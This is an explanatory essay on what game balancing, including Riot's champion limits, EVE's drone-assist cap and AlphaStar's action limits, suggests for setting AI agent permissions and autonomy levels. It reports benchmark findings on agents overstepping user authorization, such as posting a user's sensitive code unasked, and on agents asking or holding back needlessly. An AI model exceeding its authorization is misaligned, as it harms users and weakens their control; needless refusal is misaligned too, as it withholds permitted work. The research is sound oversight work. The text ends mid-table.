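# What game balancing teaches about setting permissions and capability tiers for AI agents

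## What game balancing and agent permissions are

Game balancing means adjusting a game's rules and numbers so that no character, unit or strategy is strong enough to crowd out the others. Designers of competitive video games keep making these adjustments for as long as people play, because players keep finding strengths that nobody noticed before release. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as files, email or a web browser. Agent permissions are the limits that companies and users place on an agent. For example, they have to decide whether it may send a message or only draft it, and revisit that decision when the agent improves or causes problems.

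People who balance games and people who set agent permissions both put limits on something whose effects they cannot fully predict, watch what happens, and change the limits. Game designers do this constantly and with a lot of data, so their methods might be useful to people who deploy agents.

### Balance in a game with three units

In a hypothetical game, two players each pick archers, spearmen or cavalry without seeing the other's choice. Archers beat spearmen in 60% of matches, spearmen beat cavalry in 60%, cavalry beat archers in 60%, and identical units split their matches evenly. If players choose sensibly, each unit is picked about a third of the time, and the game is balanced. The metagame is the set of strategies players currently use, along with their reasoning about what others will use.

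Now the designers decide that archers look weak. They release a patch (a scheduled update to the rules or numbers) containing a buff (a change that strengthens an option), after which archers beat spearmen 70% of the time. Archers probably become more popular at first, but then more players pick cavalry, which beat archers. Play settles with cavalry at half of all picks and archers at a quarter, down from a third.

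The mix of units can be stable only if no unit wins more than half its matches overall, since players would otherwise switch to that unit. In the new mix, archers face other archers in a quarter of their matches and win 50% of those, face spearmen in a quarter and win 70%, and face cavalry in half and win 40%. Their overall win rate is 12.5 + 17.5 + 20 = 50%, and the same calculation gives 50% for the other two units.

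Suppose a second patch then helps archers against cavalry as well:

| Version | Archers' win rate against spearmen | Archers' win rate against cavalry | Where play settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60% | 40% | A third each |
| First patch | 70% | 40% | 25% archers, 25% spearmen, 50% cavalry |
| Second patch | 70% | 65% | Archers only |

Archers are now the best pick whatever the opponent chooses, which *Emerging Skycube* (2025) defines as strategic dominance. The designers fix this with a nerf, a change that weakens an option. If the problem is serious enough, they release a hotfix, an urgent update that comes out before the next scheduled patch.

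Real games have the same chains of effects, but much longer ones. Cook, Summerville and Colton (2017), in *Off The Beaten Lane*, describe one in *Dota 2*, a team game whose players then chose from 112 heroes. A buff to an item strengthens one hero, so players pick that hero more often, which makes a second hero, used mainly to counter the first, more valuable. Such effects can take weeks to show, and a major patch changes hundreds of things at once, so nobody works out the results on paper. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (2020) describes balancing as largely manual trial and error, in which designers use their experience to guess what a change will do.

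Designers can nerf, or weaken, part of a game without changing any numbers. *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019) gives the example of Patches the Pirate, a card in the online game *Hearthstone* that designers weakened by removing its ability to attack on the turn it entered play. The same paper gives several reasons for stepping in. Designers may have misjudged a card, players may have found a hidden interaction between cards, or the metagame may have gone stale because everyone has settled on the same best deck. Designers therefore sometimes change a game because it is dull, even though it is fair, and this motive has no clear counterpart in the supervision of AI agents.

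Balance also has no agreed definition, as *Turn-Based Combat Arena* (2026) points out. One common test is whether average win rates are equal, but the toy game shows a weakness in it. After the first patch, every unit wins exactly half its matches, yet cavalry fill half the field. Many developers therefore look at how often players pick a character as well as how often it wins, according to *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024). Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, publishes criteria for judging balance, and *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (2026) found that Riot's nerfs fall mostly on the characters that professional teams pick or ban most.

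### Units that act on their own

Automated units in a game act for a player without moment-to-moment input. They include drones, turrets and one-button combat helpers. In *Dota 2*, for example, creeps march down fixed paths and fight whatever they meet, and towers attack any enemy nearby.

Automated units need special care because designers set an ordinary weapon's numbers for a human player. Suppose a rifle does 100 points of damage and a typical player lands 40% of shots, so it averages 40 points a shot. The same rifle mounted on a turret that lands 95% of shots averages 95. The turret also reacts at once, never looks away, and leaves its owner free to do something else. A designer who balances the turret as if a person were holding the rifle will make it far too strong. Automated units are the part of a game most like AI agents, which also work fast and require little effort from their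 users.

### One agent and one inbox

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an AI agent, and they quote OpenAI's version, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". An agent's ability to act is what matters for permissions. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 deployed agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) contrast chatbots, which often do harm only when a person acts on their output, with agents, which can do harm directly.

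Suppose a user asks an agent to clear an inbox of 400 unread emails. The agent has to read messages, label them, draft replies, perhaps send some, and delete the junk. The permissions that Google lists for outside programs using Gmail don't match these steps exactly. One allows only reading. Another allows reading, writing and sending, but not immediate permanent deletion, which requires a broader permission. One permission covers sending alone, but none covers drafting alone, because the permission Google requires for drafting also covers sending. An agent whose user wants only drafts therefore also has permission to send them.

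Another layer has to restrict the agent, usually the agent product. Dust, a platform for workplace agents, requires approval every time an agent sends an email, requires approval once per recipient for drafts, and treats deleting a draft as low stakes. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists "Always ask" as the default for any action that changes something in a connected app. The person who builds the agent can switch some apps to "Never ask" or add a narrower rule, such as allowing email only to addresses at one company. Such rules have gaps. In OpenAI's example, a rule that stops an agent from searching for the word "confidential" does not stop a confidential email from turning up in another search.

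Checking permissions one at a time can also mislead. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that each permission in a chain may look harmless while the combination is risky. Reading the inbox is fairly safe if the agent has no way to send information out, and sending email is fairly safe if the agent knows nothing private. An agent that can do both can email a bank statement to a stranger.

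The usual advice is least privilege, an old computer security rule that a program should get only the access its job requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the rule to agents and recommends that the limits change with the task, so an agent might be allowed to send email while answering messages but lose that permission when it returns to sorting them. Asking the user to approve every action is no substitute, because after dozens of requests the user is probably clicking without reading. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) classifies this fatigue as a security vulnerability.

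### Four things that people confuse

Capability is what an agent is able to do, such as write a decent reply to a landlord. Permission is what it is allowed to do, such as send the reply. The autonomy level is how much it may do before a person has to approve. Two agents with the same permission to send email differ in autonomy if one asks before each message and the other never asks.

An access tier is a class of users who may use a given version of a model or product. For example, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, its personal agents, called dots, are open to Plus and Pro subscribers aged 18 and over in supported regions. After getting access, users choose separately what their dot may do on its own.

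Confusing capability with permission is probably the most harmful of these mistakes, because a good demonstration makes it so tempting. Eide and Holt (2026) call it a category error in *ARC*, a proposal for governing robots. They argue that a robot's capability stays the same when it moves from a warehouse to a care home, but its permission should change because it depends on the place, the people in it and who is supervising.

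### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They describe five levels, each defined by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they vary only this role and keep the model, the tools and the request (for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same.

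| Level and role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarizes pages on request | Plans and directs everything |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then does its share of the work | Edits the plan, takes over any step |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, asks for views on direction and sources | Comments, pauses, requests changes, but cannot take over |
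| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen or a consequential step | Approves, refuses, supplies passwords |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the logs, can hit an emergency off-switch |

The difference between consultant and approver is smaller than it looks. At level 3, the agent might ask how the user wants the report formatted, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

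These are sketches of possible products, not experiments, and the higher levels are less clearly distinguished than the lower ones. Feng and colleagues concede that if one click from the user lets a level 4 agent do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks. Their proposed test of an agent's level also partly measures capability, which they argue should be kept separate from autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, calls it level 5 if it succeeds, and otherwise adds human involvement until it does. A weak agent built to run unattended would fail the first round and be assigned a lower level.

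### Holding an agent below what it can do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates an AI system's capability and its allowed autonomy on separate scales. Capability runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where a person starts every task, through A3, where the agent acts under supervision, to A5, where people only set policy. All six authors work at ExxonMobil companies, and their framework is for the company's own reviews.

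Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which limits the level it can be given, so a C4 system can go no higher than A4. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, given how reversible the actions are and who would answer for a failure, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

Two deployed systems illustrate the procedure. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can work through the whole job from a single request, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, only as an adviser, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The company can later raise or lower either system's A level without reassessing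 its capability.

The two cases are a useful example of how a company can hold an agent below its ceiling, but they don't show that doing so prevented any accidents, because Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation of the framework to future work. The ceiling is also open to dispute. Feng and colleagues think a fairly weak agent can reasonably run alone if its task is simple and well-defined, and strictly matching the two scales would sometimes forbid this.

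### What might carry over

Three ideas from game balancing might be useful for agents. Graduated autonomy means giving an agent independence in steps. Earned permissions are those an agent gains through a record of good performance and loses when its performance falls. Under Eide and Holt's proposal, for example, a robot that stops meeting its conditions automatically drops one autonomy level. Rapid rebalancing means changing limits quickly and often as evidence comes in, the way a studio patches a game.

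Nobody appears to have directly tested the comparison between game balancing and agent permissions. The analogy is only as good as the similarity between the two in whatever makes balancing work. Balancing works partly because people play so many matches; Cook and colleagues put *Dota 2* at hundreds of thousands a day. It also works partly because players look for counters to a strong strategy without being asked. And a bad patch mostly just spoils some matches until the next patch reverses it, whereas changing an agent's permissions later cannot recall an email it has already sent.

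## How designers decide that something is too strong

An option is dominant if it has a higher win rate than every alternative, whatever the opponent chooses. Archers were dominant after the second patch in the three-unit game. They won 50% of matches against archers, 70% against spearmen and 65% against cavalry, while the highest win rates of any other unit against those opponents were 35%, 50% and 60%. Archers weren't dominant after the first patch, because they won only 40% of matches against cavalry, while spearmen won 60%.

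A game can be fair and still have a dominant strategy. If archers are the strongest unit and both players can pick them, neither player has an advantage, but neither has a reason to pick spearmen or cavalry. Canvas Network's *Level 12.0*, part of a course on game design, points out that designers therefore have to look for dominant strategies even when both sides start out identical.

Strict dominance is probably rare in a game with dozens of characters, since one bad matchup rules it out, but designers worry about anything close to it. *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods* (Jaffe, 2013) reports that David Sirlin, a designer of competitive games, considers strength tiers mostly unavoidable. Sirlin does think designers must weaken any "god tier" of characters so strong that picking one is nearly a dominant strategy. Jaffe's example is *Super Smash Bros. Brawl*, where one character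 out of 35 takes over any tournament that doesn't ban him.

### Popular, annoying or hard to master

Players often choose a character for reasons that have little to do with strength. Jaffe worked on the balance of *PlayStation All-Stars Battle Royale*, a fighting game with 20 characters. Beginners chose one he calls Character C in 14% of their plays, almost three times an even share. Yet Character C was one of the least successful characters, and skilled players chose him less than 0.5% of the time. A designer who weakened whatever was popular would have weakened a character who needed strengthening. In a 2019 post on Riot Games' */dev* blog, the designers of *League of Legends* gave Yasuo and Lee Sin as examples of characters people keep playing regardless of how well the characters perform.

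A character can also be miserable to play against without winning too often, perhaps because it is hard to catch. Riot's designers treat this as a separate problem that may need fixing even when the win rate is right. Bans reflect both problems, since players ban characters that annoy them as well as ones that beat them. According to Riot Games' *Quick Gameplay Thoughts* of March 2020, bans by top players had targeted popular, frustrating characters such as Akali but missed overpowered ones in roles that attract fewer bans, such as supports and tanks.

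Some characters are strong only when experts play them. Katarina, for instance, wins much more often when her player has experience with her. Riot Games ignores this higher win rate when choosing which characters to weaken, to avoid punishing people for practicing. The designers expect to notice a character who is too strong when mastered anyway, because professionals will pick that character or the best players will ban them.

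### Riot's four groups

Riot calls its characters champions, and its test for them the Champion Balance Framework. It divides players into four groups with separate limits. These are the limits that Riot Games published in 2019:

| Group | Overpowered above | Underpowered below |
|---|---|---|
| Average (everyone below the top 10%) | 54.5% win rate, falling to 52.5% for heavily banned champions | 49% win rate |
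| Skilled (the top 10%, except the elite) | 54% win rate, falling to 52% for heavily banned champions | 49% win rate |
| Elite (the top 0.1%) | 45% ban rate | 5% presence |
| Professional (five leading leagues) | 90% presence on one patch, or 80% on consecutive patches | 5% presence |

In the average and skilled groups, a champion's win rate limit depends on how often players ban it. The higher limit applies up to the average ban rate, which was about 7%, and the lower one at five times that, or 35%. Riot didn't publish the values in between. If the limit falls in a straight line, then for a ban rate of *b* percent in the average group it is

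54.5 − 2 × (*b*/7 − 1)/4.

A champion with a ban rate of 21% is at three times the average, halfway between one and five, so its limit is 53.5%.

The straight line is an assumption, and one of Riot's examples counts against it. In early 2020 Diana had a win rate of 53.7% and a ban rate of 23%. On a straight line, her win-rate limit under the 2019 rules would have been about 53.4%, which would have made her overpowered. But according to Dot Esports' *Riot adjusting framework for how champions are considered overpowered in League of Legends*, Riot said she was overpowered only under its newer, stricter rules. Unless the average ban rate had risen to nearly 9%, the real limit probably falls slowly at first as the ban rate rises, or falls in steps.

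A champion counts as overpowered if it crosses the upper limit in any one group, and as underpowered only if it falls short in all four. Riot Games uses a similar system for its mobile game *Wild Rift*, and its */dev* blog gives the example of Master Yi. If he won 56% of matches among average players, Riot would probably nerf him even if he won less than half among better players.

The rule is deliberately stricter about champions that are too strong than about those that are too weak. An overpowered champion spoils matches for any group that has to face it. A champion that is weak in one group does much less harm, because players there can pick another. Riot wants every champion to be strong for at least one group. It accepts, for example, that Amumu does well among average players but rarely appears in professional matches.

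In June 2020, Riot Games' designers reported on the company's */dev* blog that 81% of champions were above the lower limit for average players, 87% for skilled players, 30% for elite players and 36% for professionals. Riot required a champion to clear the limit for only one group, and 98% did, so only about three of the 148 champions needed a buff. If Riot had required every champion to clear it for all four groups, at least 100 would have needed a buff, and most of those buffs would have made the champion too strong for another group.

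Riot adjusted the limits during the first year. After buffs outnumbered nerfs in 2019, it lowered the upper limits for rarely banned champions by half a point, to 54% for average players and 53.5% for skilled ones. It raised the limits for professional play to 95% presence on one patch or 85% on two, because nerfs aimed at professionals were annoying everyone else and not adding enough variety to professional play. Riot also reported that fewer champions crossed the limits in 2020 than in 2019. This result is partly circular, since nerfing whatever crosses a limit tends to leave fewer champions over it, but it does show that the limits are usable.

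### How many games it takes

Riot judges a champion's strength by win rate in average play and by presence (how often it is picked or banned) in professional play, mainly because of sample size. Suppose a champion's true win rate is 50%. Over *n* games, the observed rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of 0.5/√*n*. About 95% of the time, the observed rate falls within two standard errors, or 1/√*n*, of the true rate. Narrowing that margin to one percentage point takes 10,000 games.

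| Games with the champion | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points |
| 10,000 | ±1 point |
| 40,000 | ±0.5 points |

Even 10,000 games is a bare minimum. With that many, a champion whose true win rate is exactly one percentage point too high would show a clear excess only about half the time, and catching it 80% of the time takes nearly 20,000 games. Designers also check the whole roster at once. With 148 champions and 10,000 games each, three or four would look at least a point too strong by luck alone.

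Professional play never comes close to these numbers. In a 2020 post on balancing for professionals, Riot Games' */dev* blog puts the maximum at around 200 matches per patch. A champion who appears in a tenth of them has played 20 games, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 22 points. Presence works better with so little data because it varies much more between champions, and 200 matches are enough to easily tell 95% presence from 40%. Professionals also practice a lot, so their choices contain information that the match results don't. They could still all be wrong, and Riot admits that a champion they ignore may simply not suit the current metagame.

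The elite group originally had the same difficulty. It contained only the top 0.1% of players, too few for reliable win rates, so Riot relied on bans. Bans mostly identified champions who were already overpowered in professional play, so the elite group's own problems went unnoticed. In 2020 Riot widened the group to the top 0.5%, after checking that nearly the same champions stood out in the larger group. This gave Riot roughly five times as many games and cut the margin of error by more than half.

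Riot could then add a win rate test. The new limit ranged from 54% down to 52.5%, alongside a ban rate limit of 50%, according to Dot Esports' *Riot is changing its criteria for how League champs are considered overpowered*. Riot set the elite win rate limits half a point above those for skilled players, because the best players can only face weaker opponents and so win slightly more with any champion. The change seems to have helped, since Riot weakened the champion Graves based on elite data before he became a strong pick in professional play.

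### What a player loses without it

Counting how often players use an option can be a badly misleading way to judge how much it matters. Chess players move the king much less often than the knights, even though being able to move the king matters at least as much. *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play* (Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, 2012) proposed measuring an option's importance by taking it away. In restricted play, one player cannot use the option, while an equally skilled opponent can use everything and knows about the restriction. The fewer matches the restricted player wins, the more the option matters.

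The toy game is small enough to work this out exactly. At release, a player without archers does best by choosing spearmen two-thirds of the time and cavalry one-third, and wins 46.7% of matches against an opponent who replies as well as possible. The other cases work the same way:

| Version | Wins without archers | Wins without spearmen | Wins without cavalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
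| First patch | 45% | 47.5% | 45% |
| Second patch | 35% | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows clear dominance. A player who loses archers drops 15 points, while one who loses either of the others drops none, because a sensible player had already stopped using them. The middle row shows why popularity is a poor guide. After the first patch, cavalry make up half of all picks and archers only a quarter, but a player who loses either one drops the same five points.

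Jaffe and his colleagues tried the method on *Monsters Divided*, a card game they were developing to teach fractions. Each player has one red, one green and one blue monster card, each marked with a fraction, and some power cards that change the fractions. In an early design with a power card that added 1/2, a player who could never play green won 13.5% of games, compared with 7.4% without blue and 7.8% without red. Losing green lowered the win rate least, so green was too weak. With a card that added 2/3 instead, the win rate without blue fell to 6.8% while the other two were around 12%, so blue was now too strong. With a card that added 2, all three win rates were 10.8%. The win rates are so low because the opponent plays perfectly and exploits the restriction.

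The designers went through about 20 versions before they had one worth testing on people. Jaffe estimates that this saved up to 20 rounds of manual evaluation, though he doesn't report a comparison with what human testers would have found. He also warns that a restriction may hurt a perfect player much more or less than a real one. Something can also be important without being too strong. A chess player who could never move the king would do terribly, but that isn't a reason to weaken the king.

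### A matching measure for agents

Agents usually have no opponent and so no win rate. The number of tasks an agent completes is a poor substitute, because users want that number to be high. Users want to limit overreach, where an agent does something its user didn't authorize.

Restricted play suggests one way to judge a permission: take it away and see how many more tasks fail. Suppose an agent finishes 90 of 100 inbox jobs when it may delete emails and 89 when it may not. A company could then remove the permission and lose only one job in 100. This is an inference from games, because the two agent benchmarks below measure what agents do with the freedom they have and don't compare results with and without a given permission.

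The more direct measure is the overreach rate. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the AuthorizationBench benchmark to estimate it. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorized. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

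The test environment doesn't block the unauthorized action, but there is always a way to finish the task without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs overall, ranging from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst. Press coverage uses the 19.2% figure. One example, SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), rightly notes that the tasks put agents in situations known to tempt them. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one. This overstates the risk, because ordinary tasks presumably contain fewer temptations.

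Comparisons within the benchmark are safer than the headline figure:

- Completion and overreach were unrelated across the 24 configurations. Three of the four models finished about 95% of tasks, and 19.1% of all completed runs included overreach.
- More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).
- In matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more under ordinary pressures than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%).
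- Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. Nobody assigned agents to ask or not to ask, so this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

The first of these results matters most for permissions. A company that gives an agent more freedom because it finishes more tasks is relying on a measure that did not predict overreach in this test.

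Sample size is a problem here too, because each configuration had 286 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points at a rate of 19%. The gap between the best and worst configurations is real, but many of the smaller gaps could be noise. Measuring one configuration's rate to within a point would take about 6,000 independent runs. Telling apart two configurations that differ by a point would take at least 12,000 runs of each, because both rates are uncertain. The benchmark's tasks are also short, and it counts only the unauthorized actions listed for each task, so it misses any other overreach.

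### Counting needless questions

An agent that asked permission for everything could score almost perfectly on AuthorizationBench and be useless. Riot has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and a measure for agents needs both too. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, counts the two errors separately. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer science students labeled the scenarios, and the majority label is the reference. Ten models judged every scenario five times. Results for four of them:

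| Model | Acts when the majority would not | Holds back when the majority would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differ much more in how often they act without asking than in how often they hold back needlessly. But these rates come from judgments about an action somebody else proposed, and such judgments predict the models' own behavior badly. When Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as real tasks with tools, every model asked for permission less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most cautious model in the table, chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments on those scenarios but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of its attempts at the tasks. The two settings differ in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

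The two benchmarks can also give opposite impressions of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest overreach rate of any configuration in AuthorizationBench, but among the ten models in DelegationBench, it had the third-highest rate of acting when it should have asked. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and settings differ, but they make either number a weak basis for deciding what a model may do.

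A good overall score can hide a failure to notice the details that matter. Pochampally's 48 matched pairs partly address this problem. The two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently, and a model that understands permissions should change its answer. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models' answers shifted in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of the pairs.

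The students agreed only moderately with one another, and Claude Sonnet 5's agreement score changes by up to 25 points depending on which student is used as the reference. When Pochampally instead wrote the rule out, the three models tested applied it correctly at least 97% of the time. Most of the difficulty seems to be in guessing what a user would want, and a company can reduce that guesswork by stating its limits explicitly.

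*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found 276 reports on Reddit of agents taking consequential steps without asking, and 81 of agents asking needlessly. The difference may show which error angers people more, but it doesn't show which is more common. In a follow-up survey of 73 users, how often people had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often Reddit users reported it.

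### Does the "any group" rule suit agents?

People who use agents differ in skill, as players do. Experienced users write precise instructions and read the log, while newcomers may do neither. Suppose experienced users give an agent 80% of its tasks and newcomers give it the other 20%. If the agent sends an unwanted email in 2% of experienced users' tasks and 12% of newcomers' tasks, the overall rate is 4%. A company with a 5% limit would miss the problem among newcomers. Checking each group separately would catch it, so the rule probably works well as an alarm for agents too.

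When Riot finds that a champion is too strong, it has to weaken it for everybody, because all players share one version of the game. A company setting an AI agent's permissions can respond more narrowly, for example by requiring approval for new users' emails but not for experienced users'.

The other half of the rule, that a champion is too weak only if it is weak in all four groups, doesn't suit agents well. Riot can tolerate a champion that is weak in three groups because players in those groups have plenty of others to choose from. A newcomer whose agent asks permission for every trivial step may have no other agent to switch to, so needless asking should count as a fault if it is excessive in any group.

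Companies may also not have enough data to apply the rule. If each group has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, four groups together have nearly a 10% chance of at least one, and the group that most needs watching may be the smallest. Riot can sort players by their match results, but agent users have no such ranking. Neither AuthorizationBench nor DelegationBench varies the skill of the user, so they don't show how large the differences between groups are.

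A company can't rely on user complaints to find overreach. In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, and people who said they had never experienced a given failure thought it harder to notice than people who had. Experience may teach users what to look for, or some users may have experienced the failure without noticing it. Either way, newcomers are probably the least likely to report overreach, so a company that wants to protect them would have to check a sample of their agents' logs itself.

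## Limits on how much automated units may do

Suppose a player owns ten of the turrets described earlier, which average 95 points of damage a shot, and each fires once a second. Together they deal 10 × 95 × 1 = 950 points a second. A designer who wants to halve that can allow only five turrets, halve the damage of each shot, or make each turret wait two seconds between shots. These limits on number, effectiveness and speed each reduce the calculated total to 475 points a second.

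Limits on firing rate and on damage per shot feel different in play, since an opponent can slip past a slow turret between shots but not past a weak one. The number of units, their firing rate and their damage per shot also multiply, so limiting one achieves little if another rises to make up for it. CCP Games, the studio behind the spaceship game *EVE Online*, once used this deliberately. *Giving drones an assist*, by its designer CCP Fozzie (2014), announced that supercarriers, a class of very large ship, would field 10 drones instead of 20, each doing twice the damage. The servers would have fewer drones to track, and the ships would do as much damage as before.

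### Fifty drones to a pilot

CCP had set a stricter numerical limit a few months earlier. A drone in *EVE* is a small automated craft that a ship launches to attack for it. Under a rule called drone assist, pilots could assign their drones to another pilot and have them attack that pilot's targets. CCP Rise's official announcement, *Rubicon* (2014), describes hundreds of ships' drones assigned to one "trigger pilot", while the other pilots had almost no responsibility. In March 2014, CCP capped the drones assigned to any one character at 50.

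CCP Rise, another designer, had explained the reasoning a month earlier in a forum post, *[Rubicon 1.3] Drone Assist change* (2014). Most players didn't enjoy large fleets built on drone assist, because one person had too much control and the rest had little to do. Drones also strained CCP's hardware more than any other weapon did.

*EVE*'s designers decided to judge delegation by its amount, meaning how long a player hands over a system or how important that system is. They had considered whether all delegation was bad, but a ban on it would also have had to cover fleet warp, which lets one pilot move everybody's ships.

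The developers set the limit by starting from a complete ban on drone assist and loosening it until it no longer harmed the uses they wanted to keep. Small ships used assist to catch vessels before they could turn invisible, small fleets used it to get around electronic jamming, and repair pilots used it because they were too busy to manage their own drones. The most important use was in incursions, where groups of players fight off computer-controlled invaders. A cap of 50 drones left room for all of these. CCP Rise also thought a flat cap would be easy to explain to players, and it would affect carriers most, because they launch ten drones each instead of five.

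Before the cap, one pilot could control all 1,250 drones in a fleet of 250 ships with five drones each. With the cap of 50 drones per pilot, the same fleet needed at least 1,250/50 = 25 controllers. A fleet of 250 carriers would have needed 50 controllers.

Players on the forum quickly saw that fleets could get around the cap by using more controllers. One complained that CCP was only increasing the number of people who call targets, and another replied that this was still more gameplay than before. The complaint is partly right, because with 25 controllers the other 225 pilots still have little to do. CCP seems to have expected large fleets to give up drone assist because coordinating so many controllers in a battle would be too much trouble. CCP Rise thought fleets were unlikely to keep relying on it and promised further changes if they did. Both posts came out before the cap took effect,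 so they don't show whether it worked.

### Making automation weaker than a person

The fighting game *Street Fighter 6* limits the effectiveness of simplified controls. Special moves in the series traditionally require a precise sequence of directions and buttons. The game's Modern controls replace that sequence with one button and a direction, but the move then does a fifth less damage, according to Ogiue Maniax's *Street Fighter 6 and the History of "Modern Controls"*. A player who needs 4,000 points of damage to win can land four full-strength moves worth 1,000 each or five one-button moves worth 800 each. If the opponent has only 2,400 points left, the reduction makes no difference, because the player needs three moves either way.

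The same percentage could be much harsher in another game. Ogiue Maniax points out that in *Super Smash Bros.* a weaker blow may fail to finish off an opponent. Game Informer (2022) reported that Capcom, which makes *Street Fighter*, wanted Modern and traditional controls to be equally competitive. But Capcom allows Dynamic controls, a third scheme in which the game picks the attack, only in local play.

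*World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game, has had a Single-Button Assistant since 2025. The player presses one button repeatedly, and each press uses the recommended attack. Blizzard's *The War Within* says the assistant adds a small delay between abilities, and Mein-MMO's *For WoW, you will soon only need one button* gives the delay as 0.2 seconds. Blizzard uses this limit on speed to make the assistant less effective. A character who acts once a second gets 60 actions a minute by hand and 50 with the assistant, a loss of about 17%. A character who acts every 1.5 seconds drops from 40 to about 35, a loss of 12%.

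The delay applies when the game acts for the player, but Blizzard's *Feedback* explains that there is none if the game only highlights the next button and the player presses it. The assistant also won't move the character, choose a new target, heal, interrupt enemies or use the most powerful attacks.

The penalty was mild. PC Gamer's *For better or worse, a new single-button way to play* reports damage 8% to 10% below perfect play for two specializations and about 30% below for the worst. Hardly anyone plays perfectly, so the assistant still outperforms many people playing by hand. The reviewer saw casual guilds nudging weaker players to use it whether they wanted to or not. Blizzard said the assistant was performing as intended.

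The right penalty for an automated unit depends on the people it competes with, as in the team shooting game *Overwatch*. In 2016 Jeff Kaplan, the game's director at Blizzard, announced that a turret built by the character Torbjörn would do 30% less damage on Xbox One and PlayStation 4 but stay the same on PC. PCGamesN's *Torbjörn's turret nerfed on console Overwatch in first split from PC*, which quotes the announcement, gives Torbjörn's average win rate as 68% on consoles and 59.6% on PC. Kotaku Australia explained that people aim less accurately with a controller than with a mouse, while the turret's aim is perfect on both consoles and PC.

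A made-up example shows why a 30% cut might be about right. Suppose a rifle deals 100 points of damage per hit, and mouse players land 40% of their shots while controller players land 28%. A turret that averages 95 points a shot is then worth 2.4 mouse players but 3.4 controller players. A 30% cut lowers the turret's average to 66.5 points, which makes it worth 2.4 controller players.

TechRaptor reported that Blizzard's console notes listed the same cut for another character's turrets, Symmetra's. Blizzard's *Patch Notes* (2016) for that July, apparently the PC version, list no change to either character's turrets. TechRaptor thought the cut to Symmetra's turrets was a mistake, because they had one point of health each and she was already weak. Blizzard may have weakened every self-aiming turret when only Torbjörn's was causing trouble. But Mein-MMO's *Overwatch* describes early teams fielding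 five or six copies of either character.

About a year later, Kaplan said that until recently both characters had performed almost identically on consoles and PC. The damage cut probably helped, but Blizzard also limited competitive teams to one of each character that July, which may have helped too.

### How AlphaStar got around an average

The speed limits DeepMind set in 2019 for AlphaStar, its program for playing the strategy game *StarCraft II*, are still a useful lesson. *StarCraft II* players command many units at once, so speed matters a great deal. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) puts the professional norm at around 300 actions a minute. DeepMind's paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that the company limited AlphaStar's speed because the game's designers had human limits in mind, and removing those limits changes the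 nature of the game.

The version of AlphaStar that played professionals in January 2019 had four limits on its actions that applied at once, according to Vinyals, one of the researchers. The system ignored any action beyond those limits.

| Period | Maximum rate per minute | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
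| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

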